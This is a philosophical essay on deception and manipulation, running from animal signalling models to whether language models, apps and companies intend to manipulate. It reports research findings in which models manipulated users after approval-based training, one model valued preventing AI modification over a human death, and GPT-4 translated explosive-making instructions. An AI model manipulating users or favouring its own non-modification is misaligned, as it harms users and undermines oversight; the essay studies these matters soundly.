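Biologists disagree about whether animals signal to inform or to influence one another. The older view was that signals evolve because they convey information. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs rejected this view in 1978. *Animal communication as information-mediated influence* (Scarantino, 2013) reconstructs their argument with the example of an unhealthy male bird. The bird gains nothing by letting females know that he is unhealthy. If selection favours his mating call, that is because the call gets females to mate with him anyway.

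Dawkins and Krebs concluded that signals evolve because they get other animals to do things that benefit the signaller, and that "manipulating" describes this better than "informing". A male cricket could in principle roll a female to his burrow, but if he sings, she walks there, so he uses her muscles instead of his own.

Dawkins and Krebs argued that an alarm call needs to be beneficial only on average, across all calls of the same type. They were replying to the objection that a bird that gives an alarm call sometimes attracts the predator and dies.

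Dawkins and Krebs use "manipulation" in a much broader sense than the one philosophers argue about. Their sense covers a hen calling her chicks to food, provided that feeding them helps her genes survive. Reboul's definition, which also depends on who benefits, has the same weakness. Dawkins and Krebs explain well why animals signal, but their explanation doesn't distinguish exploiting a receiver from helping one.

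Dawkins and Krebs said little in 1978 about why receivers respond. Receivers evolve too, and if responding to a signal usually harmed them, selection would favour those that ignored it. In a 1984 revision, Krebs and Dawkins called receivers "mind-readers" because they use statistical regularities to predict what other animals will do. When both sides have the same interests, signals can be as quiet as "conspiratorial whispers". When their interests conflict, Krebs and Dawkins expected signals to be more like advertising, with repetition and bright packaging.

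Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010) argued in *Redefining animal signaling* that biologists who describe signals as transmitting encoded information are using a metaphor and have defined neither "information" nor "encoding". Biologists often cite Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's mathematical definition of information in support, but Owren, Rendall and Ryan consider it fundamentally at odds with the biologists' own idea. They also thought that asking whether signals are honest, or what they mean, distracts researchers from more concrete influences on communication. They proposed treating influence as the central function of signals. In an earlier paper, they had objected that talk of information presupposes cooperation and wrongly treats animal calls like words.

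Scarantino answers the charge of vagueness by defining one thing as carrying information about another if it changes the other's probability. If half of all male birds are healthy, but 90% of those that give a certain call are, then the call carries information about health. The birds don't have to encode anything or cooperate. Some calls may act directly on the receiver's nervous system, as when a courtship call makes a female sexually receptive. But she still has to choose a mate, and Scarantino thinks we need the concept of information to explain her choice.

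Scarantino also argues that influencing a receiver isn't enough to make something a signal. A strong stag that keeps pushing a weaker one makes him give up the contested resource and avoid later fights. The pushing probably evolved partly because it has this effect, and the weaker stag's response probably evolved too. But pushing a rival is coercion, not communication. Scarantino therefore defines signals as acts or structures specialised for influencing receivers by carrying information to them. The push carries information about the stag's strength, but only as a by-product of the force it is specialised to deliver.

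An anglerfish attracts its prey with a lure that looks like a worm. On Scarantino's definition, the lure carries information about worms even though no worm is there, because most things that look like worms are worms. This makes the mixed view more convincing than either of its rivals. It explains how the lure works, why fish keep being fooled by it, and why the anglerfish has one. But it counts both the lure and an honest alarm call as signals, so it needs a separate definition of deception.

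### Deception as a matter of benefit

The traditional definition says that to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain how Skyrms adapted it in 2010 to senders and receivers that may have neither intentions nor beliefs. On Skyrms's definition, a signal is deceptive if

1. it is misleading, because it raises the probability of a state that doesn't obtain or lowers the probability of the one that does,
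2. senders send it systematically, and
3. the sender benefits at the receiver's expense.

Skyrms measures benefit and harm by comparing what each side gets with what it would have got if the receiver had known the true state.

For senders that have no intentions, a requirement that the sender benefit replaces the requirement that it intend to mislead. Any definition of deception has to exclude signals that mislead by accident, and a speaker's intention to mislead shows that the result was not an accident. Fallis and Lewis argue that a benefit to the sender can show this too, because selection or learning will then reinforce the misleading signal.

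Skyrms's example is the female *Photuris* firefly, which imitates the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eats the *Photinus* males that respond. Franke represents this with a payoff table, given here with firefly labels. The sender's payoff comes first in each pair, and the male's second.

| State | Probability | Male approaches | Male stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Photinus* female, ready to mate | 2/5 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
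| *Photinus* female, not ready | 2/5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Hungry *Photuris* female | 1/5 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose that females flash in the first and third states and stay dark in the second. When a male sees a flash, the probability that it comes from a *Photinus* female ready to mate is

(2/5) / (2/5 + 1/5) = 2/3.

The male does better by approaching, since this is right two times in three. Suppose the flash came from a *Photuris* female. It has raised the probability of a willing mate from 2/5 to 2/3, although there isn't one. If he had known the truth, she would have got 0 instead of 1, and he would have got 1 instead of 0. The flash therefore meets Skyrms's definition.

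The table also shows why males don't learn to ignore flashes. A male that approaches when he sees a flash and otherwise stays away does the right thing 80% of the time. If he ignored flashes, his best strategy would be to always stay away, which is right only 60% of the time. But if hungry *Photuris* females became more common than willing *Photinus* females, approaching a flash would no longer be the better choice.

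Skyrms's first condition is easy to meet. Even an honest flash from a *Photinus* female raises the probability of a hungry *Photuris* female from 1/5 to 1/3, so it counts as misleading. Only the third condition prevents it from counting as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis accept Skyrms's basic idea that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but think his formal definition counts too many signals as misleading.

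According to Martínez, they would instead ask whether a signal leaves the receiver's probabilities further from the truth overall. One measure they mention is logarithmic and depends only on the probability of the true state. By this measure, the *Photuris* flash isn't misleading in Franke's table. The flash rules out the second state, which raises the probability of a hungry *Photuris* female from 1/5 to 1/3. This brings the male closer to the truth, even though the flash lures him to his death. Martínez suggests that misleadingness should also depend on payoffs, since some errors harm a receiver more than others. The male's error matters so much because it tips his decision towards approaching.

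### Judging a signal on its own

Skyrms's definition has more trouble with a game in which the two sides mostly want the same thing. Fallis and Lewis illustrate the game with an imaginary species. A third of the females are terrestrial, a third amphibious and a third purely aquatic. A male has to choose where to mate without knowing which kind he has met. The first payoff in each pair is the female's.

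| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another. The first signal amounts to "I am terrestrial or amphibious". A male that receives it has an expected payoff of 5 on dry land, 5 in the water and 8 on the beach, so he chooses the beach. By Skyrms's definition, an amphibious female has deceived him, because her signal raised the probability that she was terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, and she got 10 instead of 2 while he got 8 instead of 10.

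The female's signal was true, and the male knew everything about her that it could convey. He also does better with the signals than without them, averaging about 8.7 instead of 6.7. At worst, she is like a job applicant who truthfully says he has managed "fewer than ten" people.

Martínez objects that Skyrms's approach judges signals one at a time, when what matters to both sides is the whole channel, meaning the pattern that connects states to acts. In the arrangement just described, females average 10 and males about 8.7. In another stable arrangement, males average 10 and females about 4.7, because amphibious and aquatic females share a signal and the male never chooses the beach. Martínez also describes a compromise halfway between these, in which females average about 7.3 and males about 9.3:

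- terrestrial females send a "dry land" signal 30% of the time and a "beach" signal otherwise,
- amphibious females send a "water" signal 70% of the time and the "beach" signal otherwise, and
- aquatic females always send the "water" signal.

A team trying to be fair to both sides might choose this arrangement. Among the females that send the "beach" signal, 70% are terrestrial and 30% are amphibious. When an amphibious female sends it, she lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 33% to 30%, and gains at the male's expense as before. By Skyrms's definition, then, there is deception in a channel that balances both sides' interests. Martínez adds that in the arrangement that suits males best, the male gets the outcome he wants by never choosing the beach. If the female manipulates the male in the first arrangement, he seems to manipulate her in this one.

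The compromise isn't stable, because terrestrial and amphibious females would gain by sending the "beach" signal every time. Natural selection would tend to undermine it, so it may not occur in nature. This hardly affects the objection, since even the stable arrangement that favours females leaves males better off than they would be without signals.

However, judging only the channel as a whole can excuse harmful signals. *Photinus* males also do better by responding to flashes than by ignoring them, even though some come from predators. The benefit comes entirely from *Photinus* females. Franke's table combines the two kinds of female into one sender, but the flashes of *Photuris* females, considered alone, only ever harm the males that respond to them. Whether a channel serves both parties therefore depends on which senders we group together.

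Martínez is right that harm to the receiver on one occasion doesn't show exploitation. But a signal that benefits the receiver on average can still sometimes deceive, just as a friend who is nearly always honest can still tell a lie.

### Explaining why receivers respond

Another way to distinguish the firefly from the amphibious female is to ask why receivers respond to the signal. Franke proposes that a signal means a given state if senders use it in that state, if they evolved to do so because of how receivers respond, and if receivers evolved that response because senders use the signal in that state. Male fireflies approach flashes because the flashes often come from willing mates. The flashes that come from predators are not part of the reason, so the flash means only that a *Photinus* female is ready to mate, and *Photuris* sends it falsely. In the other game, males go to the beach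 because the signal comes from both terrestrial and amphibious females, so it means "terrestrial or amphibious" and is true whichever of them sends it.

Franke admits having no exact account of what it is for behaviour to evolve because of something. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao offer a way to calculate a signal's functional content in systems that a selection process keeps at equilibrium. Their baseline is what each side would get on average if the receiver did its best without any signals. A state belongs to a signal's functional content only if senders use the signal in that state and both sides then do better than the baseline.

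For the fireflies, the baseline is 0.4 for the sender and 0.6 for the male, which would always stay away. When a willing *Photinus* female flashes, both get 1. When a *Photuris* female flashes, she gets 1 but the male gets 0, so her presence is not part of the signal's content. In the mating game, the baseline is 4 for females and about 6.7 for males. The shared signal gives them 10 and 8 whether the female is terrestrial or amphibious, so both states are part of its content. The calculation matches Franke's conclusions about both games and fits ordinary judgments about deception better than Skyrms's definition does.

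Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, also define deception by function, counting a trait as deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation. They drop the requirements that the deceiver benefit and the victim lose. They expect deceivers to benefit in most cases, but don't want to make this true by definition. Their account could also cover human deception, including lies that help the hearer, such as the host's lie to get the guest away from a violent visitor. Skyrms's definition would exclude that lie because the host doesn't gain at the guest's expense.

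### Function in place of intention

These accounts let us distinguish deception from error without knowing what is in the sender's mind. A bird may give an alarm call because it has mistaken a falling leaf for a hawk, or it may call when it has seen no threat but other birds are eating something it wants. Both calls are false, and both may leave the caller alone with the food. But if birds keep giving false alarms around food because this gets them more to eat, only the second call belongs to a practice whose function is to mislead.

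Function also provides a standard for calling a signal false, as Millikan's account did for declarative sentences. It works less well for separating informing from directing. In the simplest game, the same history of success supports reading the monkey's call either as informing or as directing. Games that separate the two add deliberation, a second receiver or a second part to the signal.

Purely historical accounts of deception have trouble with one-off acts. Tufted capuchin monkeys give false alarm calls to distract dominant monkeys from food. Suppose the first one ever to do this called by chance and got a meal. On such an account, its call did not yet have the function of misleading anyone, but after enough repetitions, a call with the same sound and effect is deceptive. This may be acceptable for monkeys that have no plans, but it isn't for people. The host in version (d) may never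 have lied about a train before and may never do it again. General habits of lying could have a history, but only the host's plan explains why this guest hears this lie on this evening. Training can also give an artificial system's signals a history, but that doesn't settle whether the system has intentions.

In version (c), the last train really does leave at ten, and if hosts mention trains just as often when they aren't expecting anyone, the remark doesn't change the probability that a visitor is coming. Under Skyrms's definition, it then carries no misinformation and so can't count as deceptive. Whether it is manipulative depends on why the host chose to say it, but these models include neither the host's reasons nor anything like rational persuasion. A male firefly can't ask the female for her reasons, so it is hard to say what *Photuris* would have to do to influence him fairly.

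The function of a misleading signal does not explain why we blame its sender. A female *Photuris* firefly's flashes have the function of luring males to their deaths, but nobody thinks she should have behaved differently. A robber who lures a victim by imitating their partner in text messages also gains from a misleading signal, but we blame him because he could have understood what he was doing to the victim and decided against it.

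## Attributing intentions to language models, organisations and other unsettled speakers

The travel app in version (f) of the train remark, like the robber with the fake text messages, sends messages to get something out of people, but nobody picked "The last train leaves at ten" with this guest in mind. The app's software tried many sentences and kept the ones that sold tickets. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* explains that such cases are awkward for intention-based accounts because algorithms don't seem to intend anything, and their makers need not have manipulative intentions either.

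A defender of intention-based accounts could conclude that the app manipulates nobody. They could instead look harder for an intention, either in the company that runs the app or in the software's behaviour.

### How an intention can fail to be settled

A settled intention, as Bratman describes it, resists reconsideration and shapes further planning. Speakers can fall short of this in at least four ways:

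- The intention may be absent. A recorded announcement plays at ten whether or not anybody is on the platform.
- It may change with context. A chatbot may favour the cheapest ticket when a passenger asks for advice, and the dearest when somebody asks it to write an advertisement.
- It may be spread over many people. A copywriter drafts the sentence about the last train, an analyst finds that it sells tickets, and a manager approves it in a list of fifty without reading it.
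- It may be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which of two aims the speaker has. Everything a chatbot does and would do might fit equally well with an aim to inform the guest and an aim to sell a ticket.

An indeterminate aim is different from an undiscovered one. Joan's relatives could find out why she sends expensive gifts by watching what she does when nobody feels guilty. If a chatbot's aim is indeterminate, no further observation would settle what it is.

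### Organisations

People say that a company wants to sell more tickets without supposing that it has a mind of its own. They might mean that most of its employees want this, but the employees could all privately hope that the company fails and still carry out its sales plan because they are paid to.

On Bratman's account of shared intention, each person must intend that they act together, through plans that fit with the others' plans, and all of them must know this about one another. Two friends organising a surprise party satisfy these conditions. The copywriter, the analyst and the manager may not, since they may never have met.

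Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can have intentions of its own because it has rules about who decides what, and on what grounds. Such rules can produce a decision that most of the people involved reject. Suppose three directors must decide whether the app should send the sentence about the last train. They agree to send it only if it will raise sales and hurrying customers is acceptable.

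| Director | Will it raise sales? | Is hurrying customers acceptable? | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tomas | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the rules tell the directors to vote on the two grounds and act on the results, the company will send the sentence even though two of the three directors oppose it. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss such votes in *Group Agency* (2011) and argue that nobody can work out a group's attitude to a question just by counting its members' attitudes to it.

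This is a good reason to attribute the decision to the company, but it doesn't show that the company intended to mislead anyone. Suppose the last train leaves at midnight. The copywriter knows this but thinks the sentence is for a different train line, and the analyst knows only that the sentence increases sales. Between them they have all the information a liar would need, but neither intends to deceive anyone.

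The company's response to a passenger's complaint would be better evidence. If a manager with the authority to withdraw the sentence learns of the complaint and keeps the sentence because it sells, it seems fair to say that the company now intends to mislead people. Before that, "careless" describes the company better than "manipulative", at least on accounts of manipulation that require an intention to mislead.

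### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way to attribute beliefs and desires to a system regardless of what it is made of. It involves predicting the system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. For example, a person playing chess against a computer may expect it to protect its queen without knowing anything about its program. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's view that anything whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

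*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this approach, which philosophers call interpretationism, to language models. Roughly, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. This hypothesis explains what people do but adds nothing to our understanding of apples. The paper's evidence is that language models can use new names to refer to things. Attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to a model explains this ability more easily than describing the details of how the model works does, and for an interpretationist that is direct evidence that the model has them.

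The case may be stronger for language agents, which combine a language model with other software, such as a written memory. *AI Wellbeing* discusses an agent that plans a Valentine's Day party, and suggests that the best candidates for its beliefs are sentences stored in its memory. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. Someone who requires both for belief could deny that a system has beliefs even if it behaves exactly as a believer would.

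A common objection to the intentional stance is that it attributes intentions to too many things. One can predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it wants the room to be warm. Interpretationists can answer that such a description is justified only if it predicts or explains more than a simpler one. By that standard, there is little reason to attribute intentions to the travel app. "It wants to sell tickets" predicts that the app will drop a sentence that stops selling, but so does "It sends the sentence with the highest sales rate", which is also more exact. Nobody has an equally simple rule for predicting what a large language model will say next, so attributing beliefs and aims to it is more useful.

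The intentional stance can also be less reliable when applied to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a version of this stance but reports two problems with it. Changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

### Characters and the models that play them

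One explanation of both problems is that a language model plays characters whose aims are not its own. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated this view in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A person who offers to play thinks of an object before the first question. A language model can answer every question consistently and name an object at the end, but if someone reruns the last step, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. This suggests that it hadn't settled on either object beforehand.

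The same could be true of an aim. Suppose a chatbot tells the guest about the last train, and the guest asks why. It may answer on one run that it was worried about the guest's journey, and on another that the company has tickets to sell. Neither answer necessarily reports an aim the chatbot had before the guest asked.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) compares conversation with a chatbot to make-believe. A reader can learn a lot about whaling from a novel's narrator without thinking that the narrator exists. Similarly, a passenger could treat a chatbot as a helpful clerk, and rely on the times it gives, without believing that the clerk exists.

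A listener who acts on what a character says can still be harmed, even if the character is make-believe. An actor playing Iago doesn't deceive the audience, because they know it is a play, but a con artist playing a bank official deceives the victim. We attribute that deception to the con artist because he has a purpose in playing the part. If a company instructs a language model to play a ticket clerk who will say anything to make a sale, the company's purpose explains the lies in much the same way. If nobody gave such an instruction, and the model took on the part because the conversation resembled a sales call, there may be no purpose behind the character.

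Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that people who ask a question want to know something and think the hearer may be able to tell them. On the role-play view, one could say that the clerk meets a condition like this while the model doesn't. For practical purposes, it may be enough to treat a model together with its instructions as the speaker. That speaker could have an aim that lasts the whole conversation with the guest, even if the same model has a different aim in its next conversation.

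### How stable a model's preferences are

Researchers can test how much of a model's behaviour stays the same when the context changes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which state they would prefer in each of many pairs. They swapped the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one wouldn't look like a preference.

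They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility, μ, and some random variation around it, σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a σ of 0.5, then x should win about 92% of the time. The better these probabilities match a model's choices, the more its choices resemble those of an agent with a single scale of values.

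The match improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z, but z to x. In the largest models, the probability of finding a cycle among three sampled outcomes was below 1%. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense.

Their questions had almost no context, whereas people usually ask models to do a particular task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices inside tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared them with choices made without a task. Five models made over 1.2 million choices. In part of the experiment, they compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Two tasks produced significantly different choices in 37% of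 the comparisons. The researchers also reworded the prompt for one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which made a significant difference in only 10% of comparisons.

Trhlik and colleagues also had the models choose between 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money and changes to the AI system itself. The broad order hardly varied, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two contexts. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest, so an outcome worth two of another in one context might be worth about five in a different one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing for school, it ranked preventing a modification to an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, but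 it did so in none when it had no task.

Other evidence is similarly mixed. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied the choices of nine open-weight models about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable choices stabilised quickly over repeated samples and stayed the same when the wording and order changed, though the models often disagreed with one another. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined how often 30 models chose a long-term option over a short-term one under eight framings. The rate shifted by more than 20 percentage points in some models and barely changed in others. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to state their preferences about code, such as how many comments it should have, and separately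 to choose between pieces of code. Their choices consistently contradicted their stated preferences.

These results are compatible if rewording a question changes a model's choices less than giving it a different job does. They don't show why the job matters. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it infers the user expects. The second could happen without the first, just as a speechwriter can praise one candidate in the morning and a rival in the afternoon without a change of opinion.

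The trade-off between informing and pleasing people bears more directly on manipulation. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five, and the speaker must choose between remarks such as "terrible" and "not amazing". The model treats the choice as a weighted sum,

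U = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × presentation,

where presentation is the value of appearing to strike a certain balance between the other two. From many choices, researchers can estimate the weights that best explain them.

Murthy and colleagues told language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. The instructions changed how much weight the models gave each goal in the expected directions, but the changes were larger than those similar instructions produce in people. A person asked to be kind still gives considerable weight to the truth. So a chatbot's aim to inform may be real enough for us to predict what it says to one user, but too dependent on its instructions for us to predict what it will say to the next.

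A speaker can manipulate someone even if the speaker's aim is short-lived. A host who thinks of the visitor only when the guest stands up, and then mentions the train, can have the same aim as a host who planned it all afternoon. The instability of a model's preferences is therefore a better objection to claims about its character than to claims about what it intended by a particular reply.

### The guaranteed-outcome test

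To attribute an aim to a particular reply, observers need a way to distinguish its intended effects from its other effects. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed checking whether the agent would still favour its action if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, a test they developed in three steps.

The first step compares the action an agent took with an alternative. The agent intended to cause an outcome if the alternative would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted to start the fire if the car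 were going to be destroyed anyway. Similarly, the worker who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house, but only for the wages, doesn't intend the poisoning.

The second step allows an agent to act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends, and to reduce her taxes, and no single benefit would be enough. If she were guaranteed only the tax deduction whether or not she gave, keeping the money still wouldn't be as good as giving it, so the first step wrongly implies that she didn't intend to get the deduction. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee a set of outcomes together, and require that no smaller part of the set would make the alternative just as good. This requirement excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives.

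The third step allows for circumstances. Suppose a video service recommends addictive programmes to increase viewing time, and one viewer falls asleep with the app running. The viewing time would have gone up whatever the service had recommended. Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome only in as many circumstances as are needed to make the alternative just as good. This excludes the sleeping viewer, because guaranteeing that the app would keep running makes no difference.

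In a simplified notation, the comparison is

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with y guaranteed in w].

Here E[U | a] is the agent's expected payoff from its actual choice, a. The right side is the payoff from an alternative, a′, if, in the circumstances w, the outcomes y turned out as they would have under a. The agent intended y in w if the inequality holds and no smaller y or w would make it hold.

This calculation uses the agent's own payoffs and beliefs about the world, which observers often don't know. Ward and colleagues therefore added a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They proved that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice however the situation changes, and switches choices only when it gains by doing so.

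Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued when the user had mentioned an apple instead. In another trial, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

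The test concerns only the intention with which an agent acts, so the banana trials show that an aim guided a few of GPT-4's replies, without showing that GPT-4 was committed to keeping that aim in another conversation.

### Two sentences in a travel app

Suppose the travel app can send either sentence A, "The last train leaves at ten", or sentence B, "Trains leave every half hour". The company earns €1 for each ticket. Of every 100 guests, four buy a ticket whichever sentence they see, two buy one only if they see A, and the rest never do. The table shows what the company earns from 100 guests.

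| What we guarantee | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €6 | €4 |
| A sale to every guest | €100 | €100 |
| A sale to the two guests whom only A persuades | €6 | €6 |
| That every guest believes the last train leaves at ten | €6 | €6 or €4 |

When a sale isn't guaranteed, the app chooses A over B because A has a 6% chance of producing one and B only 4%. If every guest were certain to buy, the app would no longer favour A. The app therefore sends A with the intention of making a sale, according to the first step of the test.

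The third row shows which sales the app intends. If sales to the two guests whom only A persuades were guaranteed, B would be as good as A, so the app intends only those two sales. The other four buyers would have bought a ticket after either sentence. This result depends on which alternatives the observer includes, and it holds only if the app has to choose between A and B. If the app could also send nothing, and nobody would then buy a ticket, all six sales would count as intended, because sending nothing would earn €6 only if all six were guaranteed.

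The last row tests whether the app also intends to change what guests believe. Suppose A sells more tickets because guests conclude that the last train leaves at ten. Then B would sell just as many if guests got that belief some other way, and the belief would be an intended means to the sale. If A instead sells more because it is short and sounds urgent, B would still earn only €4 even if guests had the belief, which would then be a side effect.

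The behavioural version requires the software to change its choice, and a tie might not make it do so. Suppose A also costs half a cent more to send than B. Normally A still earns more, at €5.50 from 100 guests against €4 for B. If every sale is certain, A earns €99.50 and B earns €100, so software that is still learning should switch to B.

If the company has turned the learning off, however, the app will keep sending A whatever we guarantee. The app then has no intention under the behavioural test, although the process that chose the sentence would have had one. The guest would receive the same words whether the learning is on or off, so that setting seems a strange basis for deciding whether someone has manipulated the guest, unless we treat the process and the finished app as one system.

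### Acting as if pursuing an incentive

A speaker can intend to sell a ticket without intending to manipulate anyone. In 2023, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger proposed calling a system manipulative when it behaves as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone. They found that earlier definitions depended on incentives, intent, harm and covertness. Their definition doesn't require harm, so it could cover an app that tricks people into catching a train they would have regretted missing.

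Ward and colleagues objected that it isn't clear exactly what acting "as if" involves, and offered their test partly to make such claims precise. The travel app's incentive is the €1, and the last row of the table shows how to test whether the app intends to change the guest's beliefs.

The same method could also apply to covertness. Suppose the app could add "We chose this message because it sells tickets", but doing so would cut sales from six to three in every 100. The app would leave the explanation out, but it would have no reason to if every sale were certain. It therefore acts as if it were hiding its purpose in order to make sales. If the explanation made no difference to sales, leaving it out would only be a side effect of how the company built the app.

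On the first set of facts, and if A works through the guest's belief, version (f) meets the 2023 definition even when the last train does leave at ten. The app is harder to fit into the intention-based accounts that philosophers wrote with people in mind. Noggle's 1996 definition requires the influencer to have some idea of what the guest ought to believe or feel, and Whitfield's requires a belief about what the guest wants. The test gives no grounds for ascribing either to the app. Baron's account requires only the aim of getting one's way and recklessness about how, so ascribing an aim to the app brings it closer to meeting that account, though the app can't be careful either.

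The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise for systems like this one. Manipulation in the fullest sense requires intent, but technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, as Pepp and colleagues suggest, or exert what Sven Nyholm calls "manipulation-like" influence. This compromise distinguishes the app from a scheming host, but it leaves open whether manipulation in the looser sense deserves the usual moral criticism.

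Carroll's later paper, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024), describes further training a safety-trained language model to get a thumbs-up from users. The model's ratings rose, but it also learned to manipulate some users. In one simulated case, the system's memory recorded that a user called Pedro was addicted to methamphetamine. The researchers had rewarded approval, not manipulation, so anyone looking only for a designer's intention to manipulate Pedro would have found none.

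### Objectives, prompts and blame

In the travel example, we know the payoffs because we made them up. A company could look up what its own software maximises and rerun the experiment with sales guaranteed, but an outsider could do neither.

Knowing what the designers rewarded isn't always enough to tell what an agent intends. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that researchers trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed it directly in front of the agent, the agent still ran to the end, so by the behavioural test it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, passed the test. Both agents had been rewarded for getting the coin, so the reward alone couldn't show which of them intended to get it.

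With a language model, an observer usually guarantees an outcome by describing it in the prompt, which may change other things as well. In one of Ward and colleagues' trials, GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Perhaps it hadn't connected the French text with explosives until the user named C-4, in which case the test would be wrong. Or perhaps it had, and the new wording made avoiding harm count for more than being helpful, in which case the test might be right.

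The results from Trhlik and colleagues make this problem more serious because they show how much changing the surrounding task can alter a model's choices. Comparisons like that between the banana and the apple help, because both add a fruit to the prompt but only one achieves the goal. An observer could also repeat each trial in many wordings and in several tasks. If the verdict still changed between tasks, it would be more accurate to say that the model has the intention when writing advertisements, for instance, than to look for one correct answer.

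Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition of intention can apply to anything that adapts to changes in its situation. A thermostat would count as intending to warm a room because it stops heating when the room is certain to stay warm anyway. They reply that ascribing intentions becomes more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. That is a reasonable answer to whether the description is useful, but the guest may want to know whether anyone is to blame.

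Finding an intention in the software with the test doesn't settle who is to blame. If the guest complains, the software will change its sentence only if complaints reduce sales. It can't understand that the guest felt tricked, or regret misleading them. The people who run the company can, whether or not any of them planned to mislead a guest. The encyclopedia notes that one could call an algorithm manipulative because its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. An employee who saw that guests were buying tickets in a false panic and left the sentence in place would be open to blame, even if every test showed that the app intended nothing.

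## Classifying communication without reference to the speaker's intention

A guest who buys a train ticket in a false panic has much the same complaint whether a scheming host, a careless company or a piece of software caused the panic. Tests for intention may help decide whom to blame, but they give unclear results for many AI systems. Several philosophers have therefore tried to define manipulation and deception without referring to the speaker's intention. Lawmakers deciding what to ban and researchers deciding what to count must also choose whether to consider intention.

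### Why the influence is there

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson argue for leaving intention out altogether. In their post for Cardiff University, they imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that will interest them, as measured by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows American users of all kinds extreme right-wing videos that call for insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Both users who sympathise with the videos and users who find them repulsive keep watching, and the engineer expected none of this.

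Something seems to have manipulated the users who hate the videos. Since the engineer wasn't trying to manipulate anyone, Pepp and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did it. They first consider defining an influence as manipulative if it makes people's beliefs, emotions or desires fall short of some ideal, for instance by bypassing their rational decision-making, but they point out that this definition is too broad. For example, Daniel is three months sober and has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger hasn't manipulated Daniel, even though the stranger's looks bypassed his reasoning.

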